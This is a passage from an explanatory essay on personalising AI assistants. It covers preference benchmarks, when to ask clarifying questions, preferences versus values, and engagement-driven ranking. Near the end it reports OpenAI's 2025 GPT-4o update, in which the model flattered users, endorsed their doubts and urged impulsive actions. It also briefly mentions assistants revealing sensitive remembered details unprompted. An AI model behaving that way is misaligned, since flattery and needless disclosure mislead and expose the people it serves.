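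| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

Random choices would succeed on 12.5% of pairs, so most models could often recognise when a preference applied, but they rarely wrote answers that reflected this. Even on pairs where a model had chosen correctly both times, it used the preference in both written answers at least 71.8% of the time, although the preference applied to only one. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may do better when choosing because one of the replies shows that the preference can be set aside.

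Making the memory shorter didn't reliably help. Filtering it by topic wouldn't either, because a user's taste in music is relevant to a playlist whether she is running or stretching. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success at writing from 17.9% to 26.8%, a much smaller improvement than in BenchPreS. This may be because jokes in a letter to a tax official, as in BenchPreS, are plainly out of place, while models tested on PairPref had to infer from the situation that a preference no longer fitted.

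The low scores for written answers partly depend on what counts as suitable. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee has just enough credit at a market for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. A language model judged this a failure because the user had asked what to order there and then. But someone who drinks only one kind of coffee might prefer to wait. The situations were also synthetic, and Lu and colleagues left out answers that covered both possibilities without choosing, such as "X if you're alone, Y if you have company". The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern, which is that all eight models used the preference both times in most pairs.

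### Users with no history

A personalised system has no data on a new user's preferences. VPL then has to rely on the curve for z that all users share, and PAL can start from the average of its existing users' weights. Someone who wants to stretch would probably get the fast list at first, as she does from an ordinary assistant.

Researchers reply that a little data can be enough. After 20 comparisons from a new user, PAL predicted preferences between Reddit summaries as well as it did for known users. VPL still beat the ordinary model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of a user's answers, and matched it when they reversed half, which leaves no information about the user. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a method designed to learn from few examples used 30 to 300 comparisons and came close to the accuracy of separate, fully trained models. Using the reward model of the most similar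 existing user was barely better than not personalising. However, all of these users were simulated, with tastes that never changed, and even 20 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who wants a playlist quickly.

Another approach is to let new users benefit from others' experience without inheriting their preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system in which assistants share instructions on how to do a task and which preferences to look up, but not the users' preferences themselves. A shared instruction might be "before choosing exercise music, check which activity it's for".

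In a test with delivery, shopping and travel tasks, one model succeeded 7% of the time without memory and 27% with the user's own preferences. Sharing instructions raised this to 29%, but also sharing other users' preferences lowered it to 26%. The shared instructions helped most when an assistant had little relevant experience of its own. They can include a step such as checking the user's activity, but the assistant still needs information about this user to know that they are about to stretch.

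### Privacy and reinforcement

Personalising also means keeping records about users, which can reveal more than the users intended. Someone who keeps choosing religious advice has probably revealed her religion, even if she never mentioned it. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier research in which assistants brought up sensitive details from memory when the task didn't need them. Dong and colleagues say real products will need strong safeguards.

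One way to protect users' privacy is to collect less data about them. VPL uses only a few of a user's choices and no personal details, but those choices can still be revealing, since the encoder works because they show what kind of user someone is. Hu and colleagues' system prevents one user's assistant from searching another user's preferences, but personal details stay out of the shared instructions only if a language model removes them as told. A written value profile lets a user see what the system has inferred about her, but anyone else who obtained it could read it just as easily.

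A system that learns what people like may also reinforce what they already think. Dong and colleagues mention stronger biases, political polarisation and filter bubbles, in which people see only material that suits their existing views, though they didn't measure any of these. A system that learned from the PRISM participant who dismissed correct replies about COVID vaccines could give him fewer correct replies. What a system offers can also limit what it learns later. If the runner gets only fast lists for a year, she can choose only between fast lists, and the system can't learn from her choices that she has taken up stretching.

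Dong and colleagues also argue in favour of personalisation. If a small group of researchers and companies decides how every assistant behaves, everyone gets that group's views, and personalisation gives others a say. Gârbacea's proposal to keep factual accuracy the same for everyone would deal with the vaccine replies. It wouldn't settle a case like that of the person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and always gets advice that draws on faith, since neither religious nor secular advice need contain a factual error. Her choices would look the same whether she is glad of that advice or no longer sees any other kind.

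## When should a system ask, and when should it assume?

If an assistant can't tell from a user's history what they want today, it can ask. For the playlist request, it could ask "Is this for running or stretching?" and then give every user a list worth 10 points. If it doesn't ask and knows only that 60% of users are runners, the best it can do is the mixed list, which is worth 6.4 on average. The question is therefore worth up to 3.6 points, and the assistant should ask it if the average user would lose less than that in time and effort by answering.

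Stretchers get most of this benefit. A runner gains 2 points from being asked the question rather than given the mixed list, and a stretcher gains 6. Compared with getting the fast list, which pooled training favours, being asked gives a stretcher 10 more points and makes no difference to a runner.

Sometimes the assistant has a clue, such as what the user asked for last week. A guess that is right with probability q for either type of user is worth 10q points on average and, as before, beats the mixed list only when q is above 64%. Asking adds 10(1 − q) points, which is 2 points when q is 80% and half a point when q is 95%. If having to answer a question takes away 1 point, the assistant should ask when its guesses are right less than 90% of the time.

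The assistant can guess and let users correct it. It could provide the fast list and say it has assumed the user is going for a run. Runners could start at once, and stretchers could write back for the slow list. A question slightly inconveniences every user, while this guess inconveniences only the stretchers, who have to notice the mistake and correct it. If 40% of users are stretchers, asking first is better only if a correction is more than 2.5 times as much trouble as answering a question. Correcting a playlist may not be that much trouble, but recovering wrongly deleted files would be.

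The assistant can also avoid asking by providing both lists, labelled by activity. This works well when a request has two possible meanings. But if the request leaves open two activities, four genres and three lengths, the assistant would need 24 lists to cover every combination, and only three questions to find the right one.

### Why comparing single replies discourages questions

Language models often guess when a question would be more useful. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, describe a request about "football" in which GPT-4 and Google's Gemini each assumed one meaning of the word. The researchers suspect that preference data encourage this. Annotators usually see the conversation so far and compare only candidates for the next reply. For the exercise playlist, they might compare a finished list of songs with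 a clarifying question. Anyone picturing a run will probably pick the list. Even an annotator who notices the ambiguity has to imagine what the assistant would do with the user's answer. Automated judges that give clarifying questions low scores add to the problem.

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose judging each reply by how the conversation turns out:

1. The model produces several possible replies to a request, including questions and direct answers.
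2. Each annotator answers the questions according to what they would have meant by the request.
3. The model uses those answers to reply again.
4. Each annotator judges whether they ended up with what they wanted.
5. The reply that satisfied the most annotators wins. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages unnecessary questions.

The fast playlist would satisfy 60% of users. Asking a question first would satisfy everyone, provided the assistant made good use of the answer, so asking would win if we counted satisfied users. But runners get the fast list either way, so in a vote they would choose to get it immediately if answering a question were even a slight nuisance. Asking would then lose 60–40, even though it would help stretchers far more than it would inconvenience runners.

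The researchers tested the method on factual questions from Google searches, using simulated users instead of human annotators. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 had several answers depending on what the person meant. The table shows the results for three small models. The score, F1, combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found, and the maximum is 100.

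| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, by imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, with preferences between single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, with preferences based on the outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Choose whether to ask, with preferences based on the outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

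Training on outcomes raised the models' scores by 5 to 7 points over what they achieved by imitating examples. An existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, was much less useful for choosing between questions, changing scores by −0.6 to 2.4 points.

Asking also helped on questions with only one answer, where Llama 3's score rose from 31.2 when it answered directly to 42.9 with outcome-based training. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users knew the expected answer before they replied. Although the researchers discarded replies that stated it, others may have contained hints that someone who really needed the answer couldn't give. The comparison between the two kinds of preference is more reliable, because both versions had the same simulated users.

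Models had more trouble learning when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose asked about 56% of the time. Its decisions matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It was somewhat better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly. A separate model trained to decide when to ask matched people's judgements 59% of the time, but the overall score was slightly lower, perhaps because clarification doesn't always help the model answer an ambiguous question.

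### Do questions help real people?

An earlier study had language models interview real people. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe the aim as minimising a combination of two costs:

α × (the user's time and effort) + β × (how far the system's decisions differ from the user's)

The weights α and β set how much each cost matters. The playlist calculation makes the same trade-off, with both costs measured in points.

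The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles someone would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants for up to five minutes, using yes-or-no questions, open questions or invented cases for them to judge. Others wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. GPT-4 then used the interview or the paragraph to predict each person's decisions on new cases.

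Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs for all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm this for the stealing cases. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing. Questions can also raise cases people haven't thought of. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", but later accepted an address ending in ".edu". Five minutes of questions may be reasonable to set up a system someone will use for months, but it's far too long for making one playlist.

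### When asking makes the answer worse

In *PrefDisco* (2025), Li, Bose and colleagues tested whether models could discover a new user's preferences in a short conversation. They took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented users. Each user cared about certain features of the explanation, such as how much jargon it used, and those features could vary from problem to problem. The models had up to five turns to ask questions and answer the problem. A language model played the user, answering truthfully but volunteering nothing.

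Each of 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved the problems with no information about the user, after asking questions, and with a full description of the user's preferences. A language model scored how well the explanations suited the user, giving more weight to the features that mattered most to them. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the model had achieved by asking:

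100 × (score after asking − score without information) / (score with full description − score without information)

For example, a model that scored 3 without information, 4 with the full description and 3.2 after asking would get 20. If asking had lowered its score to 2.9, it would get −10.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and test (29%), the result was negative, meaning that explanations suited users less well after the model had tried to find out what they wanted. The best result was about 40. Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Explanations tended to suit users better when models asked more, but making models ask exactly two, four or eight questions worsened results on mathematics and science problems and improved them on social reasoning.

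Trying to suit the user also made models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of problems without information about the user, 61.8% with a full description of the user and 60.1% after asking questions. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when models didn't have to ask. Li, Bose and colleagues suggest that models trained heavily on mathematics rely on a narrow set of methods and make mistakes when a user needs a different one, such as one that avoids advanced calculus.

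These results are better evidence of a weakness in the models than of how often asking questions would fail with real users. Language models chose which features each user cared about, and three people who checked a small sample agreed only moderately about which features were relevant, so a model might have lost points for a reasonable choice. The newest models tested were from 2025. The study also concerned how to explain an answer, which can involve many small preferences at once. By comparison, a question like "Running or stretching?" is easier to think of, and its answer is easier to use.

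### How much should a model ask?

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), by Dutta, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, tested newer models on requests with a more limited set of meanings. Each simulated user had a short list of details that together identified what they meant. A request about senior employees might leave open whether "senior" refers to age, role or joining date. The user revealed a detail only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. If the model asked about anything else, the user told it to use its best judgement.

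The researchers counted incorrect assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions as failures. In the playlist example, the model might give the fast list to a user who is stretching, ask about her activity again after she has answered, or ask what picture she would like on the cover. Irrelevant questions counted for less early in the conversation, when the model had little information. If a request had two possible meanings, an irrelevant question counted as half a failure before the user revealed which one she intended, and as a whole failure afterwards.

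Without special instructions, models usually guessed. On ambiguous factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.81 incorrect assumptions per conversation, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.88. Both asked few unnecessary questions. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions and measured how often it completed a conversation without any of the three failures.

| Instructions | Factual questions | Database queries | Charts |
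|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Ask whenever a request is ambiguous | 24.6% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| Instructions tuned to avoid the failures | 39.5% | 44.8% | 32.0% |

On factual questions, telling the model to ask reduced incorrect assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. Asking was an improvement for chart requests, because they left more details open and the model's first guess was wrong more often.

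To write the tuned instructions, the researchers had an AI coding tool review 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations for recurring mistakes. One was choosing the best-known meaning, such as a film when the user meant a radio programme. Another was asking ever finer questions about a point the user had already settled. In the playlist example, a user who answered "stretching" would be asked whether the stretches were static or dynamic, and then whether they came before or after a workout.

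Dutta and colleagues describe the tuned instructions as Pareto-optimal because no other approach they tried was at least as good on all three kinds of failure and better on one. Giving no instructions and telling the model to ask about every ambiguity are also Pareto-optimal, so the rise in conversations without failures is stronger evidence that the tuning helped. The instructions came from conversations about the same three kinds of task, so they may help less with other tasks. The measure also counts an unnecessary question and an incorrect assumption equally, although someone who wants a playlist for stretching would probably rather answer an extra question than get the wrong playlist.

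The tuned instructions changed GPT-5.4's final accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on each task. The simulated users corrected wrong guesses, so the model often reached the right meaning eventually. Real users might give up sooner or not notice the misunderstanding.

### How people describe the playlist they want

The simulated users knew exactly what they wanted from the start, but real people often work it out during the conversation, as Chaganty, Leszczynski and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Single Items*. They collected 917 conversations in which one person asked for a playlist for an occasion in their own life, such as walking to work. A second person with expertise in music played the system, suggesting songs and replying to comments. The first person could listen to each song and mark it as liked or disliked. Each person averaged about 5.7 messages per conversation, and the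 final playlists had about 19 songs.

In a sample of 41 conversations, 46% of the preferences users expressed were about artists and 19% were about genres. Only 11% were about activities, but users tended to mention these early and name artists as examples later. Users expressed a preference in 80% of their turns, while the experts asked for one in only 29% of theirs. So users gave many details without being asked directly, often in response to songs they had just heard.

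One user asked an expert for a workout playlist. The expert asked about favourite artists, and the user named Jay-Z and Eminem. The user called one suggestion, "Young Forever", a great song but too slow for a workout. In the next round, the user said the same about "So Ambitious", even though they had marked it as liked. A system that learned only from the likes would have kept that song and suggested others like it. The expert had never asked about tempo, and the user didn't mention it until a song was too slow.

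A first attempt can therefore work like a question, especially when people can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. The dataset doesn't show how many turns people would choose to take to build a playlist, because participants had to complete at least five rounds. It also doesn't show how often people leave out the activity, since the researchers asked them to begin with an occasion.

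### Writing the context down before comparing answers

Developers can also make comparisons clearer by supplying the missing details themselves. Malaviya and colleagues invented answers to an average of nine follow-up questions per request, such as what the budget is for a holiday in Switzerland. Human reviewers considered about 76% of the questions they checked important. Few users would answer nine questions before getting a reply, but an annotator can read invented answers without any user having to provide them.

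The details made automated judges more consistent. When five of them compared the same answers, the share of judgements that matched the majority rose from 64–73% to 75–81%, depending on the pair of assistants. Agreement among human evaluators rose less, but about 80% of their judgements matched the majority when one answer met more of the listed details than the other. Written context seems to help most when the answers differ in how many of its details they meet.

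Showing the details only to human evaluators didn't change the winner in any of the three pairs of assistants. When the assistants also used the details to write new answers, the winner changed in two pairs. One was the reversal between GPT-4o and Gemini. In the other, Google's Gemma had lost to AI21's Jamba, 39% to 54%, but now won, 49% to 34%. Each comparison used only 100 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the results suggest that a ranking based on vague requests can be a poor guide to which assistant will do better once it knows what the user needs.

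Pitis, Xiao and colleagues apply the same idea to reward models. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), they split the task into working out the context and judging the answers in that context. For a request x and two answers, let Δ_z be the true difference in value between the answers in context z, and let p(z) be the probability of that context given the request. Hats mark the model's estimates. Their result is:

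error ≤ Σ p(z) × |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| × |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The left-hand sum measures mistakes about what people want in a known context, and the right-hand sum measures mistakes about which context applies. Mistakes about which context applies matter more when the context strongly affects the comparison.

Suppose the reward model scores the fast list 10 points above the slow one for a runner and 10 points below it for a stretcher. Both scores are correct, so the left-hand sum is zero. But the model's estimate of the share of runners is 80%, when the true share is 60%, so it estimates the fast list's average advantage as 6 points instead of 2. The right-hand sum is 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.2, or 4, which equals the error. A clear answer to "Running or stretching?" would remove that error. If the choice were between real songs and made-up titles, the same mistake about the share of runners would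 hardly matter.

This approach helps only if reward models use the context they are given. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference between two answers, so a model that doesn't use the context can be right only half the time. In one example, the user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One context calls for verified facts about nutrition and history, and the other for the economic effect on the food industry.

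Existing models did better when they had the context but sometimes did not fully use it. After training on these examples, a 7-billion-parameter reward model predicted preferences in context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B on the datasets tested. The researchers deliberately made the examples clear, which also made them fairly easy. Real contexts would often be vaguer, and somebody would first have to think of them.

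Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators' time may be better spent describing contexts than ranking more answers to vague requests. They expect a request to have fewer relevant contexts than possible answers, so describing contexts could be an efficient way to learn users' preferences. For playlists, a few labels such as "running", "stretching" and "weights" could apply to thousands of different lists. The assistant would also learn from those labels which questions are worth asking.

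### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the original version's default behaviours. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that a later version has a guideline telling models to state their assumptions as well. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every rule has a level of authority and that a user's request can take priority over a lower-level rule. Someone who writes "don't ask me anything, just make a playlist" should therefore get a playlist without any clarifying questions.

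OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) also treats misunderstanding as a safety risk. It gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It says the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and ask questions "as appropriate". That fits the calculation for the playlist, where a question has value only if the answer could change what the assistant does. The two requests call for different behaviour partly because the wrong songs are easy to replace, while deleted files may be gone for good. The assistant can therefore state an assumption and provide a playlist, but it should ask before deleting files.

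OpenAI has continued to revise these rules. Its August 2026 update clarified what an assistant should do when a request relies on a false or unsupported premise, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another update, on October 29, that gives clearer guidance on human intent, memory and personalisation. But preference data can conflict with a written rule. If annotators compare only single replies and favour the finished playlist, training will reward the assistant for guessing when the rule calls for a question.

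## If a system served every user's intent, would it serve their values?

Suppose an assistant always finds out what each user means by asking the right questions. A runner with a half-healed knee asks it for an exercise playlist. She tells it that the playlist is for a run, that her knee hurts, and that the music should help her push through the pain. Her request is no longer underspecified, and a list of fast, loud songs would give her what she intends.

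Whether it would serve her values depends on what else she cares about. She might be running a last race with a dying friend and think it worth a month of limping. Or she might care most about still being able to run at sixty, without realising that today's run puts that at risk. In both cases she would choose the fast list over the slow one and probably press thumbs up.

### What a preference leaves out

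*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that more preference data can't close this gap, because preferences are the wrong target. Under the usual approach, which the paper calls "preferentist", a person's values are a set of preferences, acting rationally means satisfying those preferences as fully as possible, and an AI system should therefore satisfy them too.

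A preference only ranks one option above another, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think of values as concepts, such as health, beauty or helpfulness, that people use to both describe and judge things. In their model, people evaluate each option separately by each value, weigh the results against one another where they can, and then choose. The fast list does better on achievement and the slow one on health, but the runner's choice shows only the result of weighing them. An assistant with both evaluations could suggest music for a hard swim, which might satisfy both values. A reward model that had learned only that she prefers fast to slow would not particularly favor that suggestion.

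Sometimes people can't complete the weighing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in the new country would decide the choice, but for many people it wouldn't. Numerical scores can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher. If the person had to choose and did so at random, the Bradley-Terry model would give the two countries equal scores, as it would two identical playlists.

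The researchers accept that a single score is often good enough. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade cost against quality, or time against comfort. A single score is probably good enough for an ordinary exercise playlist too, but it may not be for a playlist for running on an injured knee.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms of its role rather than preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, that means following the ideal of a good assistant, which they sketch but don't claim to settle. A good assistant admits that it may not know what the user values. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate request, and it may refuse to help her harm someone else. Such an assistant might ask what her physiotherapist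 had said about running before making the fast playlist.

They also think existing training is closer to this than its developers suggest. OpenAI's annotators judged answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so their choices were evidence about those standards, which were the real target. This reading fits most of the InstructGPT instructions, except the advice that annotators go by their own preference in borderline cases.

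### The case for informed preferences

Someone who thinks the assistant should serve preferences can accept much of this criticism. On their view, it should aim for what the runner would want if she knew the facts and had thought them over. The fast list is wrong for her if she would skip the run on learning that it could keep her from running at sixty, but not if she would still run with her dying friend. Her values would shape that choice, so nobody else would have to decide which of them matter most.

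Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works when people change their minds because they learn something, but not when their values themselves change. The runner could know the same facts about knees at twenty-five and at sixty, yet reach different conclusions about whether the run was worth it.

Defenders of informed preferences also have to explain how anyone could know what she would conclude from reflection she never did. An hour with her doctor might lead her to a different conclusion than an hour with her coach, and defenders would need a reason to trust one over the other. And as Gabriel pointed out, a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

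Those who want assistants to follow the norms of a role have to explain who sets those norms and why the runner should accept them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on the norms, which brings back the problem of choosing a rule for people who disagree. A poorly chosen norm could also be paternalistic. If the norm were never to encourage anyone to exercise while injured, the woman running with her friend would lose encouragement she had good reason to want.

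In practice, the two views often lead to the same recommendation, because an assistant that respects the runner's values has to estimate what she would want on reflection. They differ more clearly when a user's informed wish would harm someone else, or when reflection leaves the user undecided.

### Can behaviour separate wishes from mistakes?

Both views require the assistant to distinguish what the runner wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the assistant can't do this from her behaviour alone.

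They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a score to every action in every situation, according to what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases and errors. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation:

p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They prove this by choosing a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Each row of this table therefore explains why the runner chooses the fast list.

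| What she wants | How she turns wants into choices |
|---|---|
| To run hard today | She picks whatever best serves her wants |
| To protect her knee | She gives too much weight to the next hour |
| To protect her knee | She always picks whatever serves her wants worst |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the fast list regardless |

More observations wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't avoid the problem either, because her reply is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume something about how it relates to what she wants.

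The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd ones, because simplicity doesn't favour the sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. If we start with any sensible account of the runner, reverse everything she wants, and make her planner reverse it back, the new account predicts the same behaviour and needs only a little more code. An account in which she wants to do exactly what she does is among the simplest, because it adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour.

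They also conjecture that a realistic account would be more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects her. The problem of reversed wants doesn't depend on this conjecture. All of the results about simplicity depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make them all the time. When friends watch the runner limp home and agree that she made a mistake, they must share some idea of what she wants and how people go wrong.

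The Bradley-Terry model, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. This assumption rules out a person who always chooses badly and lets a developer estimate scores from choices. But if the runner makes the same mistake every time, the model learns the mistake as a preference.

A more specific assumption can reveal more. If a developer assumes that people give too much weight to the near future, they could compare the playlist the runner chooses the night before with the one she chooses as she ties her shoes, and use the difference to estimate the size of that bias. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a broader assumption, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so choices made after longer thought are better evidence of what they want. But Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to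 derive people's biases from their limited computing power. If either assumption is wrong but still fits the behaviour, more of the same data won't expose the error.

### One more song

A common assumption is that people have an impulsive side and a more considered one, and that the considered side's wishes are the real ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this assumption to study online platforms that observe what people do and try to give them more of it. Their example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl may make things worse, although the same conclusion might be right if the bowl held salad.

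Their model also fits an app that plays one song after another while the runner exercises. While she still wants to run, each song is worth v to her, minus W, the value of what she could be doing instead, such as resting her knee. After each song, she still wants another with probability q. Once she has had enough, she gets nothing more from running, but a catchy song keeps her going anyway with probability p. Before she starts, her considered side weighs up the whole session and stays at home if the expected value is negative. If she runs, the averages are:

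- **Number of songs:** 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)
- **Net value to her:** (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The table shows what happens with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the app | q | p | Average songs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Songs that she wants more of | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Catchier songs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much catchier songs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
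| The catchiest she will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A ten-song session can be worth 10 to her or nothing, and the length of the session doesn't show which. If the app makes the songs any catchier than in the last row, she stops using it, though its figures would have improved steadily up to that point. The company in this model wants to make its users happy and has no wish to exploit her, but it goes wrong because it takes longer sessions as a sign of happiness.

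Catchiness can sometimes be good. If each song's value also rose with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1, her net value would rise from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 when p was 0.55, then fall. The number of songs would keep rising until p reached about 0.9, when she would quit. A company would need to know which kind of song it was offering, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help. For example, the app might ask some runners the next day whether they were glad they had kept going.

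The model shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the considered side is right, which may not always be true. The runner may have planned to stop at five kilometres and kept going because her friend was still beside her, and she might later defend that impulse rather than the plan.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs up seems closer to a considered judgement than session length does. It also comes from the person who made the request, so no annotator has to guess what they meant. But users' own ratings can also mislead a developer, as an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT showed.

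According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might have told the injured runner that pushing through the pain was brave, which is probably what she hoped to hear.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that information remembered about users sometimes made the problem worse, but had no evidence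 of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish figures for how much each change contributed.

The tests before launch mostly missed the problem. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

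It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try models earlier. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

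These remedies draw on both views of what an assistant should aim for. Considering long-term satisfaction is meant to get closer to informed preferences, while blocking a launch over the model's behaviour applies a standard for good assistants. The testers who noticed the problem knew OpenAI's written rules well, which is some evidence that judging by a standard can reveal problems that don't show up in ratings. But user feedback also helped expose the problem once many more people had the update, so preferences can still be useful.

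OpenAI published its detailed account within a week of the reversal, too early to report whether the new process worked. Developers still use ratings from users, as Anthropic's 2026 training summary for Claude Opus 5 shows.

### Asking people what they value

A developer could also ask people about their values directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried this with posts on X, which mainly ranks posts by how likely users are to engage with them. GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include pleasure, achievement, tradition, personal security and caring. Each user had a weight from −1 to 1 for every value, and a post's total was the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value.

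Suppose the runner gives achievement a weight of 1 and personal security a weight of 0.5. A post about finishing a marathon with a broken toe might score 6 for achievement and 0 for security, for a weighted total of 6. A post about staying safe on dark roads might score 1 and 5, for a weighted total of 3.5. If she swapped the weights, the totals would be 3 and 5.5, and the safety post would come first.

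In the first experiment, 141 people in the United States answered a 57-question survey about their values, then compared two unlabelled 20-post versions of their own X feed. One used X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value the person had rated highly. Participants correctly identified the feed with more of that value in 76.1% of 564 comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89.7% for caring but only 47.1% for avoiding upsetting other people.

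In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and watched their feeds change. They later had to recognise a feed that applied their settings to new posts. Those who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more than one. A mixture of values was harder to recognise, although changing still more sliders made little difference.

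Among the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with the values in their survey answers, so what they wanted to see was related to their own values but far from identical. The order of posts in their feeds had almost no relation to X's order, with an average correlation of 0.06. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see, but the correlation alone can't establish that, because a random shuffle would also give a figure near zero. People recognised their feeds, which is better evidence that the sliders worked, and the researchers report similar results when they compared those feeds with shuffled ones.

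But recognising a feed doesn't show that someone is better off with it or would keep using it after a single session. If the runner turned achievement up, she could easily recognise a feed full of people who had run through injuries, and that feed might encourage her to do the same.

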